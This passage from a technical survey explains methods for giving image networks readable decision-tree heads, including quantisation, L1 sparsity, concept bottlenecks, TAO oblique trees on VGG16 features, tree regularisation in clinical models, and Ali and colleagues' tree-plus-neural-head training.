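Theory still covers only small networks. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025), which studies one-bit networks, restates the main positive result, that with a suitable substitute the estimated gradient is biased but agrees on average with the gradient of the expected loss. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, finds a case in which even the identity version behaves well. If the output weights are fixed and the first layer starts at zero, the estimator's updates are exactly those of gradient descent on a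 different, convex loss. In Yin and colleagues' unstable case, by contrast, both layers were learning. Neither proof applies to an extractor as deep as ResNet-50, so only experiments support using the estimator there.

### Keeping most features off

Even one-bit features are hard to use if half of them are on for every image. Ali and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the rounded features, averaged over the images in a batch:

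R = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖q(F(xᵢ))‖₁,

where m is the number of images and q is the quantiser. The levels are never negative, so the penalty simply adds them up. At one bit it counts the features that are on. Ali and colleagues multiply it by 0.001, so an image with 100 features on adds 0.1 to the loss. At four bits, a single feature can count for as much as 15, which makes the same multiplier considerably stronger.

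The penalty also discourages mixing. Before rounding, a vector of length 1 that lies along a single feature has an L1 penalty of 1. If a rotation spreads it evenly over two features, the penalty rises to 1.41, and over 512 features it rises to 22.6. An L2 penalty, which is based on squares, is the same in all three cases. L1 is also better at reducing small activations to exactly zero, because its slope stays constant as an activation shrinks, while the slope of a squared penalty approaches zero. At one bit this second advantage disappears, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the sum of squares equals the sum of the levels.

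"Off" means the lowest level, which doesn't always correspond to an activation of zero. In the two-bit example, an activation of zero becomes level 1, and only values below −0.5 become level 0. If the extractor ends in ReLU, the smallest activation is normally zero, so the lowest level does correspond to zero.

Sparse features are easier to interpret because a short list of the features that are on can describe an image, and a feature that is on for only a few images is easier to name from those images. The attributes people use also tend to be sparse, since most birds don't have a red crown or a hooked beak. In the bird attributes used in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), absences outnumbered presences by about nine to one on average.

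Rare features make less efficient tests. A feature that is on for half the images can supply a full bit of information at the root of a tree, while one that is on for a tenth can supply at most 0.47 bits. Rare features are more useful further down, where they may split the remaining images evenly. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore make each test easier to read but lengthen the paths.

The first version of Ali and colleagues' preprint, *Intersection Regularization for Extracting Semantic Attributes*, applied the penalty through a random mask, so it covered only some of the features at a time. A probability p controlled the mask, and its two extremes applied the penalty to every feature or to none. Ali and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 with both L1 and L2 penalties, and intermediate values worked best.

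This fits the trade-off between readable features and informative ones, but it doesn't show that the randomness itself helps. Averaged over many steps, penalising each feature half the time is the same as penalising every feature with half the weight, so changing p also changes the strength of the penalty. Isolating the effect of the mask would require a comparison with an unmasked penalty of the same average strength. The June 2021 version penalises the whole representation and includes a network with the penalty but no tree, which helps to separate the penalty's effect from the tree's.

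### Training features on human labels

Quantisation and sparsity make features simpler, but the features still have no names. Concept bottleneck models name them by training each feature to match an attribute, or concept, that people have already labelled. Koh and colleagues, who tested these models on birds and knee X-rays, resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one feature for each concept and add a loss that compares each feature with its label. The head receives only these features, so a bird model first predicts concepts such as wing colour and beak shape and then uses them to predict the species.

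The extractor and the head can be trained in three ways. In the independent scheme, the extractor learns to predict the concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, the head learns from the extractor's predicted concepts instead. In the joint scheme, both are trained together to minimize a weighted sum of the class loss and the concept loss.

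Koh and colleagues used neural heads, but a tree could replace them. In the independent and sequential schemes, no gradient passes from the head to the extractor, so it doesn't matter that a hard tree has no gradient. CART could build the tree from a table of concept values and class labels.

The drawback is that every training image needs concept labels as well as a class label. Koh and colleagues' bird data had 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes. Each label came from a single crowdworker without expert knowledge of birds, and different workers might call the same belly red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. These steps remove much of the noise, but giving a whole species the same labels ignores real differences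 between males and females and between young and adult birds.

Radiologists had to label the X-rays for features such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces. Even with 36,369 observations, Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 available concepts because each had the same value in at least 95% of the images, leaving too few positive examples to learn them accurately.

Training on attribute labels works well where they exist. In the independent and sequential schemes, the models predicted the bird attributes with an average error of 3.4%. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network and used a linear probe to find the weighted sum of its features that best predicted each attribute. The probe's average error was 9.3%. A stump on a rotated feature also tests a weighted sum, so rotating the finished representation could hardly have done much better than the probe, and the extractor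 itself has to learn different features.

The effect on class accuracy varied. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the bird images, compared with 19.9% for the joint scheme and 24.0% for the independent one. On the X-rays, all three schemes did slightly better than the ordinary network, and the sequential scheme matched it with about a quarter of the data. A doctor already examining an image may be able to label a few more concepts for less than it would cost to collect new patients' scans.

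A hard tree would be more exposed to concept errors than a neural head. Suppose an ideal tree for 200 species applies eight tests per image, each with an independent 3.4% chance of error. All eight answers are then correct for about 76% of images. With 12 tests, this falls to 66%. But a user who spots a wrong answer can correct it and follow the other branch. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with neural heads. Supplying the true values of two X-ray concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

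Concept labels also fix the vocabulary in advance, and under joint training a feature may carry information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem known as concept leakage. Ali and colleagues avoid the need for concept labels in training by using only class labels, and they use human attributes only to evaluate the result. However, class labels alone do not determine the attributes, because many different sets of features can predict the same species. They acknowledge that this makes the problem ill-posed, and they narrow the choice by assuming that a shallow tree can compute the class from the right attributes.

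## Fitting a tree to a trained network, and penalising networks that need a large one

Quantisation, sparsity penalties and concept labels all change how the extractor learns, so they don't help once a network is trained. The simplest way to give a trained network a tree head is to keep its features fixed and fit a tree that works with them as they are.

### Replacing the dense layers with a tree

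In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) replaced the dense layers of two trained image networks, VGG16 and LeNet5, with decision trees. In both networks, convolutional layers extract features, and dense layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, use those features to predict a class. They froze the convolutional layers, ran every training image through them, and trained a tree to predict the image's true label from the resulting activations.

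Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, followed the same procedure but trained the tree on the network's own predictions. The choice makes little difference if the network is almost always right on its training images, as VGG16 was (0.2% error).

Both papers use oblique trees, which test weighted sums of several neurons' activations. CART can also grow oblique trees, but these tend to be large and are often no better than single-feature trees. The papers instead use Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced in 2018.

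### How Tree Alternating Optimization works

TAO starts with a complete tree of a chosen depth, usually with random weights, and improves it a few nodes at a time. It tries to minimise

E = Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁,

where zₙ is the representation of image n, yₙ is its label, T(zₙ) is the tree's prediction, and wᵢ is the list of weights in the test at node i. The first sum measures the tree's errors. The second is an L1 penalty on the tests, and λ sets its strength.

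A hard tree sends each image down one path, so two nodes never receive the same image unless one is below the other. The errors are summed over images, and changing a node's test affects only the images that reach it. For two nodes that share no images, with the rest of the tree fixed, E is therefore a sum of one term for each node and a constant. Minimising each term separately minimises E, so TAO can optimise a whole level of the tree in parallel. It can't optimise a node and its descendant separately, because changing the upper test changes which images reach the lower one.

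The best label for a leaf is the most common class among the images that reach it. At an inner node, TAO sends each arriving image down both branches, using the current subtrees, and takes the branch with the lower loss as the image's pseudolabel. TAO then trains the node to predict these pseudolabels.

For example, suppose images of four lions, five geese and one wolf reach a node with a "lion" leaf on the left and a "goose" leaf on the right. The lions get the pseudolabel "left" and the geese get "right". The tree will misclassify the wolf either way, so TAO ignores it at this node. The node needs a weighted sum of activations that separates the lions from the geese. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so TAO uses logistic regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum to a two-way label, with the L1 penalty.

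TAO works from the deepest level of the tree up to the root, then repeats. Each image appears at most once per level, so one round takes no more computation than the depth of the tree times one logistic regression on the full training set. Unlike CART, which never revises its first test, TAO revisits the root after updating the nodes below it. E never increases if TAO accepts only changes that improve a node's own problem. TAO may still settle on a suboptimal tree, although Hada and colleagues got very similar results from five random starting trees.

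The L1 penalty also prunes the tree. If it reduces all the weights in a test to zero, that test sends every image the same way, and TAO can delete both the test and the unused branch. A larger λ therefore produces a tree with fewer tests, each using fewer neurons.

However, the standard penalty is weaker per image at nodes that more images reach, because errors add up over those images while the penalty on the node's weights stays the same. In one of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's trees, 60,000 images reach the root and 6,439 reach one of the lower nodes, so the penalty per image would be about nine times weaker at the root. The root then uses many neurons, although it is the first test every reader sees. To correct this, they multiply the penalty at each node by Nᵅ, where N is the number of images reaching it. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary TAO, and setting it to 1 makes the penalty per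 image equal at every node. The root uses 122 of the 400 available neurons in their most accurate tree, which has α = 1, and 341 in another tree, which has α = −0.25.

### Small trees with large tests

Hada and colleagues trained VGG16 on 16 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 training images per class. The last convolutional layer gave the tree 8,192 neurons to choose from. The table compares the original network with several trees on the same features:

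| Head | Test error | Tests in the tree | Neurons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense layers | 6.8% | – | 8,192 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 7.6% | 25 | 4,423 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 1 | 7.9% | 19 | 1,366 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 33 | 9.6% | 15 | 408 |
| Single-feature tree (CART) | 21.2% | 690 | 619 |

On 3,200 test images, the tree with λ = 1 makes about 36 more mistakes than the network. The tree with λ = 33 has one leaf for each of the 16 classes and uses 15 tests, the fewest that can separate them.

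The other two experiments used easier images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, LeNet5 had an error of 0.61%, and a tree with 13 tests on 800 of the network's neurons had an error of 1.67%. The tree made nearly three times as many mistakes as the network, but the best tree that Hada and colleagues cite for raw pixels had an error of 5.69% with 37 tests. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their best tree had 11 tests and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the network. It had 1,298 non-zero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the dense layers it replaced.

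These trees are small enough to fit on a page, but their tests are complex. The 11 tests in the Fashion-MNIST tree use between 32 and 219 neurons each, averaging 117. Even in the sparsest VGG16 tree, the 15 tests use 408 neurons in total, an average of at least 27 per test. A person could follow an image's path through a tree but would not want to calculate it by hand, so the trees are only partly simulatable. They are more useful for studying which neurons matter to which classes.

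### Why one neuron per test is not enough

CART's poor result on VGG16 could come from its greedy search or from the restriction to one neuron per test. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's results help separate these explanations, because they also trained single-feature trees with TAO. On the Fashion-MNIST features, the best CART tree had an error of 23.4% with 5,567 nodes, counting leaves. Single-feature TAO reduced the error to 21.8% with 4,400 nodes, and TAO with oblique tests reduced it to 11.7% with 23 nodes. The better search therefore lowered the error by 1.6 percentage points, and the oblique tests lowered it by another 10.1.

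Hada and colleagues also tried rotating the VGG16 features, which mixes all 8,192 of them without losing information. As expected from the earlier argument about rotations, this made no difference to an oblique tree with no sparsity penalty. But the original features worked better for sparse trees. A tree that used 408 of them had an error of 9.6%, whereas raising λ far enough to get a sparse tree from the rotated features gave one that used 335 of them and had an error of 11.3%.

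They conclude that this must come from the training method or the loss, since VGG16 could have learned mixed features. The architecture may contribute too, since ReLU rules out some mixtures. Either way, ordinary training seems to have concentrated the information about each class in groups of neurons, but not in single neurons that a stump could test.

### The neurons that decide each class

A tree can perform as well as a network and still rely on different neurons. Hada and colleagues checked for this by using the tree to choose which of the network's neurons to switch off.

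Each test in Hada and colleagues' trees computes a weighted sum of neuron activations and sends the image right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative, with a threshold very close to zero. The activations come from ReLU and are never negative, so switching off all the neurons with positive weights forces the image left. To push every image towards one class, they followed the path to that class's leaf and switched off the neurons that could divert an image from it. They could also slightly raise the activations that favoured the path.

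Hada and colleagues then applied the same changes to the original network, with its dense layers back in place. For each of the 16 classes, the changes made the network assign almost every image to that class. The changes that mattered involved only about 200 of the 8,192 neurons, and about 40 of the 800 in the digit network. Preventing the network from predicting a given class also generally worked, but less reliably. When they switched off all but the 1,366 neurons that the λ = 1 tree used, the network classified images about as well as before.

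A sparse one-layer head had an error of 9.8%, close to that of the smallest tree, but switching off neurons according to its weights failed for all 16 classes. A head can therefore be accurate without identifying the neurons that control the network's decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that the tree found neurons that matter to the network. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally uses them, because switching off 200 neurons at once produces activations that the dense layers may never have received in training. Hada and colleagues did not test whether retraining the network would produce similar groups, and they leave open what the groups respond to.

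The tree with one leaf per class seems to group classes by the background of their photographs. School buses, fire engines and sports cars share a branch with airliners and warplanes, while bald eagles share one with ships, killer whales and coral reefs. Goldfish, which the training photographs show in bowls, are on their own. Hada and colleagues therefore suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road, but they did not test this.

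Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also examined a single image, an oddly shaped bag that the network had mistaken for a shoe. Each convolutional neuron responds to a known area of the image, so they could map the areas that affected a given test in the tree. The test that separated bags from sneakers used 32 neurons that responded mainly to the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe usually has empty space. When they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified the bag correctly.

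### Why the tree can't improve the features

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say they cannot yet train the tree and the extractor jointly. TAO needs no derivative of the tree, because it solves a separate classification problem at each node. But the extractor learns by gradient descent, and a hard tree gives it no useful gradient.

The order of the two parts causes the trouble. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán reversed it in *Learning a Tree of Neural Nets* by placing a small network at each leaf of a TAO tree that tests raw pixels. Each network learns by ordinary gradient descent on the images that reach its leaf, and no gradient has to pass through a test. Their best MNIST model matched LeNet5's error (0.67% in their comparison) with about a twentieth of the parameters. However, a network still makes the final prediction, so this arrangement doesn't provide a readable head.

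Freezing the features is useful for explaining an existing network, since changing them would change the network. But it also means they cannot be adjusted to make the tree smaller or more accurate.

### Penalising long paths during training

Tree regularisation changes the network instead. A network can often reach similar accuracy with many sets of weights, and some of them may be much easier for a tree to imitate. Wu and colleagues look for such weights by adding to the loss a penalty that grows with the average path length of the imitating tree. They preferred path length to the total number of nodes because counting nodes would also penalise a tree for handling a few unusual cases with long paths.

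The method works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the current network and round each predicted probability to a yes or a no.
2. Fit a CART tree to these answers.
3. Measure the tree's average path length. Call this Ω(W), where W is the list of all the network's weights.
4. Train a second, smaller-looking network, the surrogate, to predict Ω(W) from W.
5. Train the main network to minimise its usual loss plus λ times the surrogate's prediction.

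The surrogate is necessary because the true path length changes only in jumps, like the output of a hard tree, and so has no useful derivative. The surrogate is an ordinary network with a smooth output, so backpropagation can estimate how each weight in W affects the path length. Training minimises the squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the true path lengths for a collection of weight settings.

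Those settings are hard to collect because each training step supplies only one. Wu and colleagues therefore add random weights and weights from separate training runs without the penalty. They also discard old examples, which become less relevant as the network changes, and retrain the surrogate regularly. In most experiments, the surrogate had one hidden layer of 25 neurons. *Beyond Sparsity*, the earlier paper on the method, reports that 100 hidden neurons gave excellent predictions for a few iterations and then much worse ones.

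The trees usually take the same inputs as the network, such as a patient's blood pressure, so their tests are meaningful as long as those inputs are. For images, Wu and colleagues gave the tree the average brightness of boxes of different sizes, while the network still took the pixels as input. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this let them trade accuracy for shorter paths, but they expect simple boxes would not be enough for richer images such as ImageNet photographs.

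### A parabola and a hidden rule

Wu and colleagues first tested tree regularisation on a two-dimensional problem that is easy to plot. They scattered 500 points over a square, labelled each by whether it lay above a parabola, and flipped 10% of the labels near the curve. They then trained an unnecessarily large network with L1, L2 or tree regularisation.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Tree regularisation gave the highest AUC at average path lengths below five. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary until it no longer followed the parabola, while the tree penalty replaced the curve with a few horizontal and vertical steps.

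The second test used artificial sequences with a known rule. At each of 50 time steps, the network received 14 binary features, half of which were noise. A hidden process moved between five states, and its state affected the other seven features. The correct answer was yes only if the process was in its first state and the first feature was on. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

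The tree trained to imitate the network had nine tests under a weak penalty and three under a strong one. The smaller tree predicted yes only if the first feature was on, the fourth was on and the fifth was off. Wu and colleagues describe this as recovering the true rule, because the last two tests point to the first state. Seven of ten training runs with a strong penalty produced the same tree.

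However, the match is only approximate. Given the probabilities for each state, the fourth feature is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree misses about half of the true yes answers. The second state also produces the same pattern a quarter of the time. A network that uses information from earlier steps can infer the state more reliably than a tree that uses only the current step.

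The figures in *Beyond Sparsity* fit this explanation. Without the penalty, a GRU with 20 hidden units had an AUC of 0.93 and an average path length of 37. A moderate penalty shortened the paths to 22 and raised the AUC to 0.94. The AUC was 0.91 at a path length of 9, and only 0.83 at 3.4.

Wu and colleagues got much shorter paths by combining the GRU with a hidden Markov model, which sorts time steps into a small number of states, and applying the penalty only to the GRU. This combination had an AUC of 0.96 with an average path length of 2.7. But the tree then describes only the GRU's contribution, and a reader must understand the hidden Markov model separately.

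### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The medical experiments used records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. For sepsis, a GRU read 35 measurements every hour and predicted five outcomes, including death and the need for mechanical ventilation. For HIV, it read 40 measurements at intervals of four to six months and predicted 15 outcomes, such as death and treatment success. *Beyond Sparsity* gives these results for GRUs with 100 hidden units, with path lengths summed over the trees for the different outcomes:

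| Penalty λ | Sepsis: ventilation AUC | Sepsis: total path length | HIV: mortality AUC | HIV: total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 94.2 | 0.82 | 67.2 |
| 70 | 0.88 | 61.0 | 0.82 | 69.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 48.2 | 0.82 | 49.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 | 26.1 | 0.76 | 23.9 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 13.4 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.85 | 76.2 | 0.76 | 62.2 |

For ventilation, the penalty could cut the network's total path length by a third without lowering its AUC, but a strong enough penalty reduced the network to guessing. The mortality predictions for HIV were more robust. With λ = 5,000, the network matched the ordinary tree's AUC with less than half the total path length. AUC fell more for other HIV outcomes, and at λ = 8,000 the AUC for predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells dropped from 0.70 to 0.50. A single penalty shared by several outcomes can evidently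 ruin the predictions for some while barely affecting others.

The speech task was to detect sounds that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g", in recordings of 630 people. Without the penalty, a GRU with 75 hidden units had an AUC of 0.96 and an average path length of 69, while an ordinary tree had an AUC of 0.87 and a path length of 59. Tree regularisation gave better results than L1 or L2 at path lengths of 20 to 30. But Wu and colleagues could only reduce the path length from about 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and they accept that 30 tests are too many to interpret. They think people may be able to follow trees with average path lengths of up to 10, but not beyond 20.

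The network and its tree agreed 88% of the time on the artificial sequences, 81% to 93% across the sepsis outcomes, 84% to 93% for HIV and 85% for speech. Some disagreement is expected because the tree uses only one time step, while the network also uses information from others. Wu and colleagues do not aim for perfect agreement, because they want the network to handle difficult cases that a small tree can't. A user can run both models and treat a prediction with more caution when the two disagree.

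A tree can also easily reach high agreement with the network when one answer is much more common than the others. In their example of a tree for high doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the network gave the same answer for 99,243 of 100,852 hourly records, so a tree with no tests that always gave that answer would agree with the network 98% of the time.

Specialists found the trees useful for checking the models. A sepsis expert thought it sensible that the ventilation tree tested measurements related to breathing. The tree for death in hospital was more surprising, because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about missing variables. These comments come from a few collaborating clinicians, not a controlled study, but they show the kind of error that a list of important features could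 easily hide.

### A separate tree for each region

One small tree may not suit every kind of patient, and a network trained to have a short average path can do so by neglecting one group of patients. To address this, Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions that an expert already recognises, such as surgical and cardiac patients, and fit a separate tree to each. They penalise the longest average path among the regions.

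Penalising the sum instead made the network give a single answer throughout some regions, because simplifying an easy region reduced the sum as much as simplifying a hard one. Penalising only the maximum made training repeatedly shorten the paths in one region while lengthening them in another. Wu and colleagues therefore used sparsemax, which spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions and gives the others a weight of zero.

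On four standard datasets, including ones on income and wine quality, regional trees performed better than a single tree at short path lengths. Average agreement across these and the two medical datasets was 89%. For intensive-care patients, one set of regions was based on a standard organ-failure score. The ventilation tree for patients with high scores had one test, of their level of consciousness, while the tree for patients with low scores had three tests, all related to oxygen.

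An intensive-care doctor said the regions matched how he thought about patients. He also noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar, and suggested new regions based on both organ failure and ventilation. But he had nine trees to read, one for each combination of region and outcome. Regional trees make each prediction easier to follow but can make the whole model longer.

Each region also needs its own surrogate, and training several at once was unstable. Wu and colleagues added weighted averages of the network's recent weights to the surrogates' training data, which cut the mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Making the tree-fitting software deterministic also helped, because the same network could otherwise produce trees with different path lengths.

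### How far the surrogate scales

The extra computing time was manageable for these networks. On the speech data, a GRU with ten hidden units took 2,116 seconds per pass through the data with an L2 penalty and 3,977 seconds with tree regularisation. Retraining the surrogate only once every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds.

Gradient descent follows the surrogate's estimate of path length, so if the estimate is wrong, a step meant to shorten the paths may lengthen them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2 penalties. They rely on frequent retraining of the surrogate to correct bad steps, and they found similar trees across repeated runs.

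Wu and colleagues report that the method scales to networks with hundreds of neurons, which is enough for many medical datasets but far short of a modern image network. A major obstacle is that the surrogate takes every weight in the main network as input. With 25 hidden neurons, its first layer needs 25 weights for each weight in the main network, or about a million for the sepsis GRU, which has 41,400. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its surrogate would need roughly 600 million in the first layer alone, and Wu and colleagues typically had around 100 recent weight settings to train a surrogate on. Giving the tree the representation instead of the inputs would not avoid this, because the tree's path length would still depend on all the weights in the extractor.

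## Training a tree and a neural classifier on one representation

In the two-head method of Ali and colleagues, a neural head and a tree share one representation. The method needs no surrogate because its loss uses the tree's predictions instead of the tree's size. The extra computation for the tree doesn't depend on the number of weights in the extractor, so the method can use a network as large as ResNet-50.

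### One epoch of training

F_q is the extractor F followed by the quantiser, so F_q(x) is the list of rounded features for an image x. The neural head G and the tree T each turn this list into class probabilities.

For a given image, let g be the output of G, t the output of T, and y the true label, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. G learns by minimising

2ℓ(g, y) + ℓ(g, t),

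averaged over a batch of images, where ℓ is cross-entropy and its second argument is the target. F minimises the same sum plus 0.001 times the L1 penalty on the rounded features.

One epoch, or pass through the training images, works as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through F, the quantiser and G. Store each image's rounded features together with G's probabilities for it.
2. Run the same rounded features through the tree from the previous epoch to get t. In the first epoch there is no tree yet, so only the label term applies.
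3. Update G by gradient descent on the cross-entropy terms, and F on those terms plus the L1 penalty.
4. Repeat these steps for the remaining batches.
5. Discard the old tree and run CART on all the stored pairs, with the rounded features as inputs and G's probabilities as targets.

CART chooses the splits by information gain, and each leaf holds the average of G's probabilities over the stored images that reach it. These probabilities contain more information than the labels, which only identify the correct class. If G assigns a photograph a probability of 0.6 for one sparrow species and 0.3 for another, the tree can learn that the two species look alike.

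Ali and colleagues limit the depth of the tree but don't give the limit, so it's hard to judge how readable their trees are, especially for 200 bird species.

### What the tree adds to the labels

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one:

2ℓ(g, y) + ℓ(g, t) = −Σ (2yᵢ + tᵢ) log gᵢ = 3ℓ(g, b), where b = (2y + t)/3.

The entries of b are never negative and add up to 1, so b is also a probability distribution. Training G on the labels and the tree's output together is therefore the same as training it on a single target that weights the label by two-thirds and the tree's output by one-third.

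Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and an image belongs to A. G gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The image reaches a leaf that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The label loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357, and the tree-matching loss is −0.5 log 0.7 − 0.5 log 0.2 = 0.983. The total is 2 × 0.357 + 0.983 = 1.696, which is three times the cross-entropy with the blended target.

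To see how this changes training, we need the gradient. G computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. With softmax, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is simply the output minus the target. The table compares the gradient with and without the tree:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
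|---|---|---|---|
| Label, y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blended target, b | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Output of G, g | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient from the label alone, 2(g − y) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with the tree, 3(g − b) | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Gradient descent moves each score opposite to its gradient. In both cases it raises the score for A and lowers the other two. With the tree, it lowers B's score much less, because A and B share a leaf, and C's score more, because C does not appear in that leaf.

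This resembles label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Ordinary label smoothing spreads that probability evenly, while the tree's version moves it to the classes that share a leaf with the image, so the blended target depends on which classes the tree has failed to separate. If the leaf contains only the correct class, t equals y and the tree does not change the target.

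The label contributes at least two-thirds of the blended target, so the true class always has the highest probability, even if the tree gives all its probability to a wrong class. A network that matched its targets perfectly would therefore classify every training image correctly. With equal weights, the wrong class could tie with the true one.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), which trains small models to imitate large ones on tabular data, uses the same algebra to combine several teachers. It notes that averaging the teachers equally is equivalent to mixing their soft labels. Mixing raised the AUC of its neural students by 0.006 but barely changed that of its tree students. The neural students had underfitted a single teacher, so the mixture acted as a regulariser. This suggests that a blended target can slightly help a neural head even when the additional teacher adds no new information,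 and an experiment on tree heads would have to rule out that explanation.

### How the tree influences the features

F receives its gradient through G. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient with respect to the scores, 3g − 2y − t, by the derivatives of the scores with respect to the features and of the features with respect to the weights of F. The tree appears only as the constant t in the first factor, so the update depends on the value of t but not on how the tree produced it.

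Yet t does depend on the features, because they determine which leaf an image reaches, and t determines how low the loss can go. Suppose a leaf contains equal numbers of A and B images and gives each class 0.5. The best possible output for an A image is the blended target, (0.833, 0.167, 0), and the loss is then three times the entropy of that target, or 1.352 in natural-log units. If better features let the tree separate the two classes, the minimum would be zero, but gradient descent does not account for this because it treats t as a constant.

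The tree term affects gradient descent by changing the target. In the shared leaf, the loss is lowest when G gives an A image odds of five to one for A over B, whereas the label loss alone would push those odds up without limit. The tree term thus reduces the incentive to encode a distinction that the tree cannot make, but it doesn't directly reward F for encoding that distinction in a single feature.

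The tree can still reinforce the distinctions it already makes. Suppose it tests whether feature 17 is at level 2 or above, and most A images pass:

1. To match the tree, G has to raise its score for A when feature 17 is high.
2. Backpropagation through G then tends to raise feature 17 on A images and lower it on others.
3. The feature separates the classes more cleanly, so CART is more likely to use it in the next tree.

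This feedback loop is plausible, but it depends on CART first finding a partly useful feature. If a distinction is spread over 50 features and none of them is very informative alone, the tree has nothing to reinforce. Quantisation and the L1 penalty may help, since both directly discourage such mixtures.

*Weakly Supervised Discovery of Semantic Attributes* (Ali, Galanti and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the method, describes the stumps as "encouraging features to have semantic meaning". The algebra supports the weaker claim that the stumps encourage features that individually separate classes, with any effect on F passing through G. A feature that responds to blue sky could separate seabirds from woodland birds as well as one that responds to webbed feet.

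The tree's probabilities also change with each refit. Suppose the leaf with equal numbers of A and B images starts by giving A a probability of 0.8. If G matched its targets exactly, it would give A a probability of 0.933 on the A images and 0.267 on the B images. The next refit would set the leaf's probability to the average of these, 0.6. Later refits would give 0.533 and then 0.511, approaching 0.5. As long as the same images reach the leaf, each refit cuts the gap between the leaf's probabilities and its true class shares to a third of its previous size. A tree trained on G's output would therefore end up with the same leaf probabilities as one trained on the labels.

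### A tree that lags behind its features

In practice, the images that reach a given leaf change over time, because F changes after every batch. CART grows each new tree from features that F produced at different points in the epoch. G then learns from that tree throughout the next epoch, while F keeps changing. On average, a stored pair is about one epoch old when the tree grown from it influences an update.

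Rounding can amplify small changes in activation. If an image's activation for feature 17 falls from 1.6 to 1.4 on the scale of the levels, it rounds to level 1 instead of level 2. The image would then fail a test it had passed and might reach a leaf for different classes. A change in the smallest or largest activation can also shift the levels of all the others.

A tree fitted while F is still changing may fit the later features slightly worse. This does limited harm during training, because the tree makes up only a third of the target. It matters more after training, because a user may want to classify images with the last tree itself. An easy fix is to freeze F at the end, recompute the features for all the training images, and fit the tree once more.

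In the first version of their preprint, Ali and colleagues refitted the tree at every batch, using all the pairs stored since the start of the epoch, including those from the current batch. A stored pair was then only about a quarter of an epoch old on average, but this method required many more trees. With batches of 16, for instance, the 5,994 training photographs of birds make 375 batches. Training took 35 to 40 epochs, so CART would have grown between 13,000 and 15,000 trees instead of 35 to 40. Each epoch took about an hour on three graphics cards.

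Another drawback of frequent refitting is that the tree starts every epoch with very little data. After the first batch of 16 images, a tree of depth 4 could give each image its own leaf. Its output would then equal G's for every image in the batch, so g − t would be zero and the tree would have no influence. As the stored set grows, each leaf averages over many images and its output starts to differ from G's. The tree's influence would therefore grow during each epoch and drop back at the start of the next. Refitting once per epoch avoids this, since every tree is fitted to the whole training set.

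The once-per-epoch schedule has its own weakness when training is short. The first version needed only two to four epochs on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. If the later version stopped equally early, only one to three trees would influence training, each for one epoch. The two versions also differ in the size of the representation, the number of bits and the sparsity penalty, so comparing their results doesn't show which schedule is better.

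### Intersection regularisation

Ali and colleagues present the tree term as an example of a more general idea. Let 𝒢 be all the functions that the neural head can compute with different weights θ, and let 𝒯 be all the trees up to a certain depth, where ω describes a tree's structure, tests and leaf probabilities. Intersection regularisation looks for the θ and ω that minimise

Q(θ, ω) = L(G_θ, y) + L(G_θ, T_ω),

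where L is the average loss over the training images. The first term pulls the network towards the labels and the second towards a function that a small tree can imitate. If some function in both classes predicted every label with certainty, it would reduce both terms to zero. Otherwise the network compromises between them, which is why they call the result a "soft-intersection".

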